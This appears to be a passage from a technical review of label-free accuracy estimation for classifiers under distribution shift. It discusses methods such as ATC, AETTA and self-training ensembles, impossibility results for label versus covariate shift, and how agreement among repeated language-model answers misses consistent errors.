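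A test set can include kinds of objects that were missing from a class's training data. The BREEDS benchmark creates this shift from ImageNet, whose classes form a hierarchy. It merges related ImageNet classes into broader ones, then uses some of the original classes in each group for training and the others for testing. A class called "bear", for example, might contain brown and black bears in training and polar bears in the test. The correct label is still "bear", and the test images may be clear.

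Garg and colleagues tested accuracy estimators on four such tasks, using corrupted and newly collected pictures of both familiar and new kinds. The table gives the estimators' average errors in percentage points for DenseNet121 after temperature scaling, with negative entropy as ATC's score.

| Task | ATC, familiar kinds | ATC, new kinds | Average confidence, familiar kinds | Average confidence, new kinds |
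|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 4.21 | 11.39 | 10.46 | 26.11 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.26 | 18.26 | 16.14 | 29.87 |
| Entity-13 | 4.19 | 6.63 | 10.88 | 21.64 |
| Entity-30 | 7.64 | 10.57 | 14.30 | 26.27 |

ATC was still the best method tested. Another method sorts predictions into ten confidence ranges and applies each range's reference accuracy to the target set. It is the bucket estimate of Aries with output probability in place of dropout agreement. On new kinds, this second method's error was 26.96 points for Living-17 and 31.53 for Nonliving-26.

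A line fitted to familiar kinds didn't hold for new ones either. Garg and colleagues fitted one for the difference of confidence, the estimate that corrects average confidence with reference labels. On new kinds in Living-17, the line reduced the estimate's error from 24.41 to 13.26 points, but ATC's error was 10.22 points without a fitted line.

These errors don't show whether confidence was too high or too low. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, show that it is likely to be too high. They trained networks of five designs and compared their accuracy and confidence on clean pictures of familiar and new kinds. On Living-17, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 56.8%, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%. In all 22 combinations of network and dataset, confidence fell by less than accuracy and the network was overconfident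 on new kinds. ResNet-50's accuracy fell less, from 76.2% to 63.6%, on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which training covered 3,427 species in 25 broad groups.

Su and colleagues then corrupted the familiar pictures just enough to cause the same loss of accuracy as the new kinds did. On Living-17, the corruption lowered ResNet-50's confidence by 19.0 points, while the new kinds lowered it by 8.9. A user might learn from the corrupted pictures that a 19-point fall in confidence goes with a 32-point fall in accuracy. If the user assumed that the two fall in proportion, an 8.9-point fall in confidence would suggest that accuracy had fallen by about 15 points, less than half the real loss.

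Correcting calibration on familiar kinds of input narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but didn't close it. Confidence also became worse at distinguishing right from wrong predictions, and temperature scaling can do little to fix that.

### Predictions that collapse onto a few classes

Some networks keep adapting to new, unlabeled data during use. If the adaptation goes wrong, a network may assign nearly every input one of a few labels, and its confidence may rise as its accuracy falls. Its dropout passes can then agree on the wrong labels, which keeps the unanimous share high.

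*AETTA* corrects a dropout-based estimate for this. It compares the label from an ordinary run with the labels from ten dropout passes and takes D, the fraction that differ. If the passes behaved like calibrated, independently trained networks, D would equal the error rate. To detect a collapse, the method averages the output probabilities over a batch of pictures and measures the entropy E of the result. E has its highest value, E_max, when every class gets an equal part. The estimate is

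error rate = D × (E / E_max)⁻³.

If a network with ten classes spreads its predictions evenly over only five of them, the entropy ratio is 0.70 and the correction multiplies the disagreement D by 2.9. A disagreement of 10% then gives an estimated error rate of 29%. If the network spreads its predictions evenly over two classes, the factor is 37, and a disagreement of 2% gives an estimated error rate of 73%.

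The correction worked well in the worst cases. On CIFAR-100 images whose type of corruption kept changing, the adaptation methods TENT and EATA caused accuracy to collapse. Average confidence differed from true accuracy by 58.3 points for TENT and 76.6 for EATA, while AETTA's estimates were off by only 5.9 and 4.2. AETTA's errors were larger in other settings. They reached 20.2 points for EATA when the network adapted to each corruption separately, and 19.2 for another adaptation method, SoTTA, on ImageNet.

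Like the nuclear norm that Deng and colleagues tested, the correction can mislead when some true classes are more common than others. Small batches cause a similar problem. The ImageNet tests had 1,000 classes but used batches of 64 pictures, so the factor would be 4.6 even if a network confidently gave all 64 pictures different and correct labels.

In AETTA, the estimates also determined when a network was reset to its original state. Resetting raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across six adaptation methods, but lowered it by 5 to 6 points for three of them.

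A network's predictions can become biased towards some classes even if the network doesn't adapt itself. In a radar study of November 2026, Zang and colleagues used 71 groups of recordings made at sea at hourly intervals. They trained eight detectors, each on one group, and tested each on the other 70. As the echoes from the waves changed, the detectors' mix of predicted classes moved away from the true mix. Zang and colleagues proved that the error rate is at least as large as the gap between the two mixes. Average confidence doesn't account for this gap, so it can suggest an error rate near zero even when the gap shows that the rate must be higher.

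The table shows average estimation errors in percentage points. "Matching" is their method of matching predictions to labels in the training proportions.

| Number of classes | Average confidence | ATC (negative entropy) | Matching | Matching with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.17 | 27.09 | 3.76 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 38.28 | 31.41 | 9.51 | 6.20 |

Average confidence and ATC greatly overestimated the accuracy of the worst-performing detectors. The reported averages weight each range of true error rates equally, so badly degraded detectors count for more than they would in a plain average.

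### Inputs that belong to no known class

A classifier has to choose a label from its list even when none fits, so all its answers for such inputs are wrong. These errors lower accuracy more than the share of confident predictions can indicate. The invented network from earlier labels 98% of unanimous pictures and 60% of the others correctly, so its accuracy is 90.4% when the unanimous share is 80%. If a fifth of the pictures in a new set show species missing from its list, its accuracy falls to 72.3%.

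Even if none of the pictures of unlisted species gets a unanimous prediction, the share falls only to 64%, and the straight line gives an accuracy of 84.3%. If half of them do, the share is 74% and the line gives 88.1%. Both estimates are too high because the line is based on 60% accuracy for less stable inputs, but the network gets every unlisted species wrong. ATC would be exact if all the unlisted species fell below its threshold, because it counts every input below the threshold as an error.

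Older experiments found that networks make highly confident predictions for many inputs that belong to none of their training classes. In 2016, researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. Dropout still produced confident predictions for some letters, while ensembles became less certain as they gained members. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) ran a similar test with more methods, and most of them gave confident predictions for the letters. The ranking of methods depended on the data. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were given pictures of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the least certain predictions, although dropout and ensembles had tended to be better calibrated on corrupted pictures.

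Newer results don't support a general ranking of ensembles above dropout. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compared methods on classifiers that recognise imagined movements from brain signals. Dropout was the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with an average score 0.057 higher than ensembles and 0.071 higher than the output probability. This makes dropout agreement look more useful for such inputs than older tests suggested, but outperforming other methods doesn't show that the unanimous share falls far enough. Detection is also harder when the broad label still fits. Su and colleagues found that three standard detectors, including the output probability, were weak at flagging new kinds within known classes.

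### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make the network mislabel it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge such inputs as a limitation of Aries. They are more dangerous than an ordinary shift because an attacker can search for changes that make the network confident in the wrong label.

Kalita and Singh tested this with a standard attack that changes a picture in small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error. They used a limit of 2/255, which usually means that no pixel value changes by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. At that limit, the output probability scored 0.37 at separating clean from attacked pictures. Chance is 0.5, so the attacked pictures tended to get higher probabilities than the clean ones. Such an attack can raise the thresholded share, and therefore the estimated accuracy, while lowering the actual accuracy.

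Repeated predictions may do better here. A score that combines how stable the label is under six mild alterations with how much they change the confidence reached 0.83 on the same task. It also found errors in noisy CIFAR-10 pictures better than the margin between the top two class scores did, but this gain did not carry over to kinds of shift missing from the data used to set it up. Kalita and Singh didn't test dropout, but the unanimous share may fall under attacks that raise the thresholded share.

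An attacker who knows about the check can look for wrong labels that are also stable. Kalita and Singh found that such an attacker can evade detection but succeeds much less often.

### Changed labels on unchanged inputs

The correct label for a picture can change while the picture stays the same. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of elephants into calves and adults, and the project that uses it raises the age at which a calf counts as an adult. Accuracy changes, but the output probabilities and dropout agreement for the same photographs don't, so any share calculated without labels stays the same. The accuracy estimate may then be too high if the network's predictions match the new labels less often than the old ones, or too low if they match more often.

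Garg and colleagues proved an impossibility result that covers this case and many others. Even someone who knows everything about the labelled source data and exactly how often each input occurs in the new data cannot, without further assumptions, determine the accuracy of every possible classifier on the new data unless they can also determine the probability of each label for each new input.

Two labelling rules can fit everything that is known but differ on some inputs. A classifier that follows one of them on those inputs is more accurate if that rule is the true one than if the other is. Its outputs are the same in both cases, so no method can use them to determine which accuracy is right.

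Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between covariate shift, which keeps the probability of each label for a given input, and label shift, which keeps the distribution of inputs within each class. Their example has two bell curves, but round numbers show the same thing. Suppose zebras look striped in 90% of their pictures and wildebeest, because of shadows, in 30%. The reference set has equal numbers of both, so 60% of its pictures look striped. The network labels every striped-looking picture a zebra and every other picture a wildebeest, so it is 80% accurate on this set. In the new set, 84% of the pictures look striped.

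- **Under label shift**, zebras must make up 90% of the new set. The network labels 90% of the zebras and 70% of the wildebeest correctly, so its accuracy is 88%.
- **Under covariate shift**, 75% of striped-looking pictures still show zebras, and 87.5% of the others still show wildebeest. Its accuracy is 77%.

The same unlabelled pictures are therefore compatible with either a rise of 8 points or a fall of 3, so no method can give the right answer under both kinds of shift.

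The two error rates are equal when both classes are the same size in the reference set and the classifier treats them alike. Garg and colleagues state that the rates differ for every classifier, but the last step of their calculation has a sign error. Their impossibility result still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the rates differ.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, July 2026) proves a related result for prediction sets. A prediction set is a list of plausible labels that a classifier returns instead of a single label. The lists should be short but still include the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%, for each class separately.

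They constructed two versions of the new data with the same inputs but different hidden labels. In the harder version, some members of a class score poorly for that class, so the classifier has to return longer lists to include the true label often enough. A rule that uses no target labels returns the same lists in both versions. It must therefore either include the true label too rarely in the harder version or return needlessly long lists in the easier one. More unlabelled inputs don't help, because the two versions have the same inputs.

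### Assumptions that permit an estimate

These results apply when the labels can change in any way. Both papers point out that estimation becomes possible once the shift is restricted, as real shifts often are. For instance, blurring a photograph of a zebra doesn't change its correct label.

Under covariate shift, one can estimate accuracy on the target set from the reference set if every kind of input in the target set also occurs in the reference set. The estimate weights each reference input by its kind's share of the target set divided by that kind's share of the reference set. In the example, striped-looking pictures get a weight of 84/60, or 1.4, and the others get 16/40, or 0.4. The weighted accuracy is 77%, which matches the accuracy on the target set.

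Label shift is enough if only one mix of classes could have produced the new inputs. One can then work out the class proportions from the unlabelled data and weight the reference inputs by class. Zebras get a weight of 1.8 and wildebeest 0.2, which gives the correct 88%. Both approaches also work when the assumption holds only for some summary of the input, as long as the summary contains everything relevant to the label.

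The weights for covariate shift are hard to calculate for photographs because they almost never repeat exactly. The BREEDS tasks also violate the covariate shift condition, because a polar bear in the target set has no counterpart in the reference set. Zang and colleagues' weaker assumption, that class proportions stay the same, gives only a lower bound on the error rate, since a detector can predict the right proportions and still mislabel individual echoes.

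Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. If 95% of the new pictures looked striped, label shift could not be the whole explanation, because even if every picture showed a zebra, only 90% would look striped. At 84%, both explanations remain possible, and choosing between them requires labels or knowledge of how the data arose.

### Networks trained to disagree

In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a group of new networks looks for the errors that one network's dropout passes may all repeat:

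1. Train five networks on the original training data.
2. Mark a target picture as a suspected error if the majority of the five give it a different label from the network under test.
3. Give each marked picture the majority's label and train the five networks again, on the original data and, with a small weight, on the marked pictures.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for five rounds in all, and report the unmarked fraction of the target set as the accuracy.

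The extra training encourages the new networks to keep disagreeing with the tested network on marked pictures. Any of the majority's labels that are right also help the new networks find similar errors elsewhere. Chen and colleagues proved that the estimate is close to the true accuracy under two main conditions. The new networks must usually be right where the tested network is right. On its remaining errors, they must be either right or divided among themselves.

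They tested two versions on 59 pairs of training and target sets. One relies on different random starting weights, and the other also trains the networks to represent old and new pictures in similar ways. The table gives average errors in percentage points for three groups of datasets.

| Target sets | Average confidence | Random starting weights | Similar representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 38.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
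| CIFAR-10-C | 35.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Digits from other collections | 40.4 | 16.4 | 2.3 |

Random starting weights did best on iWildCam, where the mix of species differs between the training and target sets. When the mix differs, making the representations similar can align the wrong classes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the better version takes some prior knowledge of the data. For the digits, the choice makes a difference of 14 points.

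The method also needs the original training data and five rounds of training with five networks for every new target set. The 59 tests included none of the BREEDS tasks. If the labelling rule has changed, the new networks learn the old rule from the training data and make the same outdated predictions as the tested network.

### Small labelled samples

Labelling a random sample of the target set gives an estimate of accuracy under every shift described here, provided the labeller applies the current rule. Even 50 labels would almost certainly reveal a gap as large as the 27.6 points between ResNet-50's average confidence and its accuracy on new kinds of animal in Living-17.

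Measuring how well a classifier does on each class takes many more labels. Han and colleagues give the minimum number their method needs before it can return anything shorter than a list of every class. To include the true label 90% of the time in every class, with 95% confidence overall, it needs 57 labels per class for 10 classes. For 1,000 classes it needs 101 per class, or 101,000 in all. Halving the permitted error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. Rare classes require extra labelling. If a species appears in 1% of the pictures, finding 57 examples by random sampling means labelling about 5,700 pictures.

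Labels also go out of date as the data change, so new samples have to be labeled at regular intervals. Labeling only when the share of confident predictions changes would be cheaper, but it could miss several of these shifts because they may hardly change the share.

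## Agreement among repeated answers from language models

Researchers can count a language model's unanimous predictions without using dropout. They randomly sample many answers to each question and calculate the share of questions on which all the answers agree. Across different models, this share tends to rise with accuracy. But it is a poor guide to how one model's accuracy changes between sets of questions, because models often repeat the same wrong answer.

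### Random answers from a fixed network

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, divides the scores by a number called the sampling temperature, and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function. It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Temperature scaling uses the same formula, but here the temperature changes the answers themselves.

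Each dropout pass changes the network and takes its top label, while sampling keeps the network fixed and draws answers from its output probabilities. The scale of the scores therefore affects how often sampled answers agree, but not how often dropout passes do. Doubling every score makes sampled answers agree more often, just as halving the temperature does.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and the three options have scores of 3, 1 and 0. The table shows how often ten answers would all agree.

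| Temperature | Probability of the top answer | Chance that all ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.999 | 99% |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 18% |

With 50 answers instead of ten, the chance at a temperature of 0.7 drops to 3%. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the top token, so consistency is trivially close to perfect, as *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) points out. Much the same happens at a dropout rate of zero.

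When a model answers with a single letter, repeated sampling only estimates probabilities that the model has already computed. Repeated sampling can add information when the model writes out its reasoning first, because a randomly chosen word early on may lead to a different conclusion, and no single set of probabilities shows how often that happens.

### Shares and accuracy on whole benchmarks

No published study appears to report a correlation between a model's accuracy and the share of questions it answers identically across repeated samples. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) made the closest measurements in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*. They asked open models each question ten times and counted the questions that got at least nine identical answers. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and MedQA, a medical exam.

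Their tables contain enough to calculate the correlation across models. On MMLU-Redux it is about 0.8 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.9 at 1.0, and the models' accuracies are typically 5 to 6 points from the fitted line. On MedQA it is about 0.7 and 0.9, with typical distances of 8 to 11 points. (The MMLU-Redux figures leave out one of two models with identical results, which look like a copying mistake.)

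The correlation is higher at temperature 1.0 partly because of how Pinhanez and colleagues measured accuracy. They scored individual random answers, so a high temperature lowers accuracy most in the models whose consistency it reduces most. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut Llama 3 8B's share from 53% to 11% and its accuracy from 59.0% to 42.8%. Llama 3.3 70B's share fell only from 98% to 94%, and its accuracy stayed at 80.5%.

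Someone with a single model needs to know whether its share of highly confident predictions follows its accuracy from one set of questions to another. In the following invented example, the model answers two sets of 100 questions, and its most frequent answer to each question counts as its answer.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 57 | 36 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 3 | 24 |
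| Not unanimous, right | 20 | 20 |
| Not unanimous, wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Unanimous share | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 77% | 56% |

Set B might contain many questions like "What is the capital of Australia?", which the model answers with "Sydney" every time. The 21 extra repeated errors account for the whole difference in accuracy, but the share doesn't reflect them.

Something very similar happened with Granite 3.1 8B Instruct, which Pinhanez and colleagues tested on both benchmarks. The next table gives percentages for it and three other models at a temperature of 0.3, with MMLU-Redux before the arrow and MedQA after it. "Repeated errors" are questions for which at least nine of the ten answers were identical and wrong.

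| Model | Near-unanimous share | Repeated errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B Instruct | 78 → 75 | 21 → 44 | 64.0 → 43.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53 → 72 | 10 → 34 | 59.0 → 51.2 |
| Granite 3.1 8B Base | 63 → 40 | 18 → 29 | 57.5 → 34.9 |
| Granite 3.0 8B Base | 52 → 29 | 11 → 11 | 59.1 → 36.9 |

All four models were less accurate on MedQA. The share of highly confident predictions fell clearly for two of them, barely changed for a third and rose by 19 points for Llama 3 8B. A line fitted to one of these models would not have fit another.

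Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) found a similar problem in *Unanimously Wrong*, where they asked Qwen3-8B each question eight times. The model gave the same answer all eight times on 59% of the questions in both MedQA and the medical part of MMLU-Pro, but 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong on MedQA and 17.7% on MMLU-Pro. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, its answers were still unanimous 29% of the time, and 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The accuracy of unanimous answers, a₁ in the earlier decomposition, fell from about 87% on MedQA to 21% on MedXpertQA, so a line that assumed a constant a₁ would greatly overestimate accuracy on MedXpertQA.

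The most favourable results for a single model come from another kind of agreement. In *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback*, Chen, Yin and Tsang (2025) had four language models label texts from ten datasets. They counted a label as consistent if the model gave it both with and without a hint, and if a small second model, working from a few labelled examples, also gave it. The correlation between accuracy and the ratio of consistent to inconsistent labels was 0.93 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4o mini, 0.81 for Llama 8B and 0.72 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Much of this correlation may come from the second model, which can disagree with an error that the first would repeat. When they used the ratio to choose among the four models, they picked the most accurate one for six of the ten datasets. Their worst choice was 7.8 points less accurate than the best model.

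For some models, output confidence may also predict performance without repeated answers. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found a strong correlation between GPT-4o's average confidence on a task's unlabelled data and its performance on that task. Smaller models' predictions of their own performance had little relation to their actual performance.

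### Comparisons between models

A model can also be consistent because its answers don't depend on the question. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models six wordings of each question on six benchmarks, with no random sampling. The correlation between accuracy and the share of questions with the same answer to every wording was 0.79 for models with more than 15 billion parameters but −0.51 for smaller ones. Four of the weakest models had identical accuracies on all six benchmarks, close to chance. This would happen if they always picked the same option number, which would also make their share of consistently answered questions 100%.

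Among stronger models, higher agreement doesn't always come with higher accuracy either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people each collected 50 answers per question from models of the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's answers matched its most frequent one, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was right on 48% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's was right on 52%. On AIME, a mathematics competition that isn't multiple-choice, average agreement was 46% for both models, but accuracy was 17% for GPT-4.1 and 24% for GPT-4.1 mini.

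Average agreement can also be much higher than accuracy. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam in five waves. In one control condition, an index of how rarely the models changed their answers averaged 0.86, while their accuracy was 55.2%.

Newer models also repeat errors. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented 1,700 questions to twelve models eight times each, with the options in a different order each time. Every model gave the same wrong answer all eight times on at least 12.1% of the questions, and one did so on 27.0%. The six general language models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, varied widely in how often they gave the same answer all eight times, from 35.0% to 80.9% of the questions, but the accuracy of those unanimous answers ranged only from 78.5% to 82.2%. This gives some support to a single line relating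 the share of unanimous answers to overall accuracy, though such a line would also require the models to have similar accuracy on the remaining questions. The two versions of Jev, a different type of system, were unanimous on 58% to 59% of the questions, within the range of the general models, but only 62% to 63% of their unanimous answers were right.

### Errors on single questions

Most studies of repeated answers test whether agreement reveals which answers are wrong. Their evidence concerns single questions, so it doesn't settle whether the share of highly confident predictions tracks accuracy over a whole dataset. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) show in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* that agreement and accuracy can differ widely. They varied finance questions in ten ways, such as rewording them, translating them or reordering the options, and recorded how consistently GPT-5.5 and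 Claude Opus 4.5 answered.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of at least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Lower consistency | 1,577 | 801 |

Only 5.8% of the consistent answers were wrong, compared with 33.7% of the others. But the consistent answers still included 60% of all the errors, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Even so, the consistent share (89.7%) was close to the accuracy (91.3%), because there were nearly as many consistent wrong answers as inconsistent right ones. ATC's threshold is meant to produce this same balance. Nothing guarantees that consistency will produce it on other questions.

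In Ding's data, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness on single questions ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was weakest for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, where 48% of the answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether a stable preference for one wrong option is enough to explain why a model's wrong answers agree so often. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from some runs, simulated independent random answers with those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in another run. For five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. If a model prefers a wrong answer, more samples measure that preference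 more precisely but don't show that the answer is wrong.

Larger models don't necessarily make fewer of these errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They called an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers and the answer at zero temperature all had the same meaning. Other errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. As a result, the unanimous share can approach 100% while accuracy stays well below it. At a temperature of 0.3, Pinhanez and colleagues measured near-unanimous shares of 98% for Llama 3.3 70B and 99% for Mixtral 8x7B, whose accuracies were 80.5% and 70.0%.

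A second model can expose some repeated errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But different models' mistakes are not independent. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, whereas chance would produce about 45 shared errors of any kind.

To correct answers that were unanimous but wrong, Wang and colleagues searched for documents that contradicted a unanimous answer and then asked the model again. On three medical benchmarks, this overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

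When copies of a model consult one another, they agree more often, but their agreement is a less reliable sign that the answer is correct. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), consultation raised the share of medical questions on which copies of Qwen3-32B agreed unanimously from 67.6% to 94.2%. The share of all questions with a unanimous wrong answer rose from 14.8% to 27.0%, so the accuracy of unanimous answers fell from about 78% to 71%. Rates of agreement among answers that influenced one another are therefore not comparable with rates among independent answers.

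### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Since agreement misses repeated errors, one could instead train a model on labelled questions to predict how likely it is to be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Ministral and Phi families. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions:

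- MMLU-Pro, on academic subjects, with four and with ten options.
- MedMCQA, on medicine, with four options.
- MATH, a collection of arithmetic problems they generated themselves, with four and with ten options.

The models predicted their accuracy before answering, and they answered without written reasoning. The researchers defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. They didn't draw repeated answers but measured consistency by rescaling negative entropy, one of ATC's confidence scores, to run from 0 to 1 for M options:

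consistency = 1 + (Σₖ pₖ log pₖ) / log M.

If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the average correlation was 0.73 on test topics left out of the training data. But for Qwen3.5-9B on MedMCQA, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on questions the model reliably got right, but also on many where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On MATH with four options, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

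The same pattern held on average across the ten models. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, by 0.12, while on MATH the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27. Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resemble the training questions. The MATH test consisted of easy multiplications, and the training set included harder multiplications and easy sums. The MedMCQA test covered subjects separate from those in training, such as ophthalmology. When models trained on MATH predicted their accuracy on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA, their confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

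These correlations are again across single questions, so they don't show whether average consistency tracks a dataset's accuracy. But they suggest that training on labels does little to prevent repeated errors on unfamiliar topics, where an accuracy estimate would be most useful. The models were small and answered without reasoning, so larger models that reason first may behave differently.
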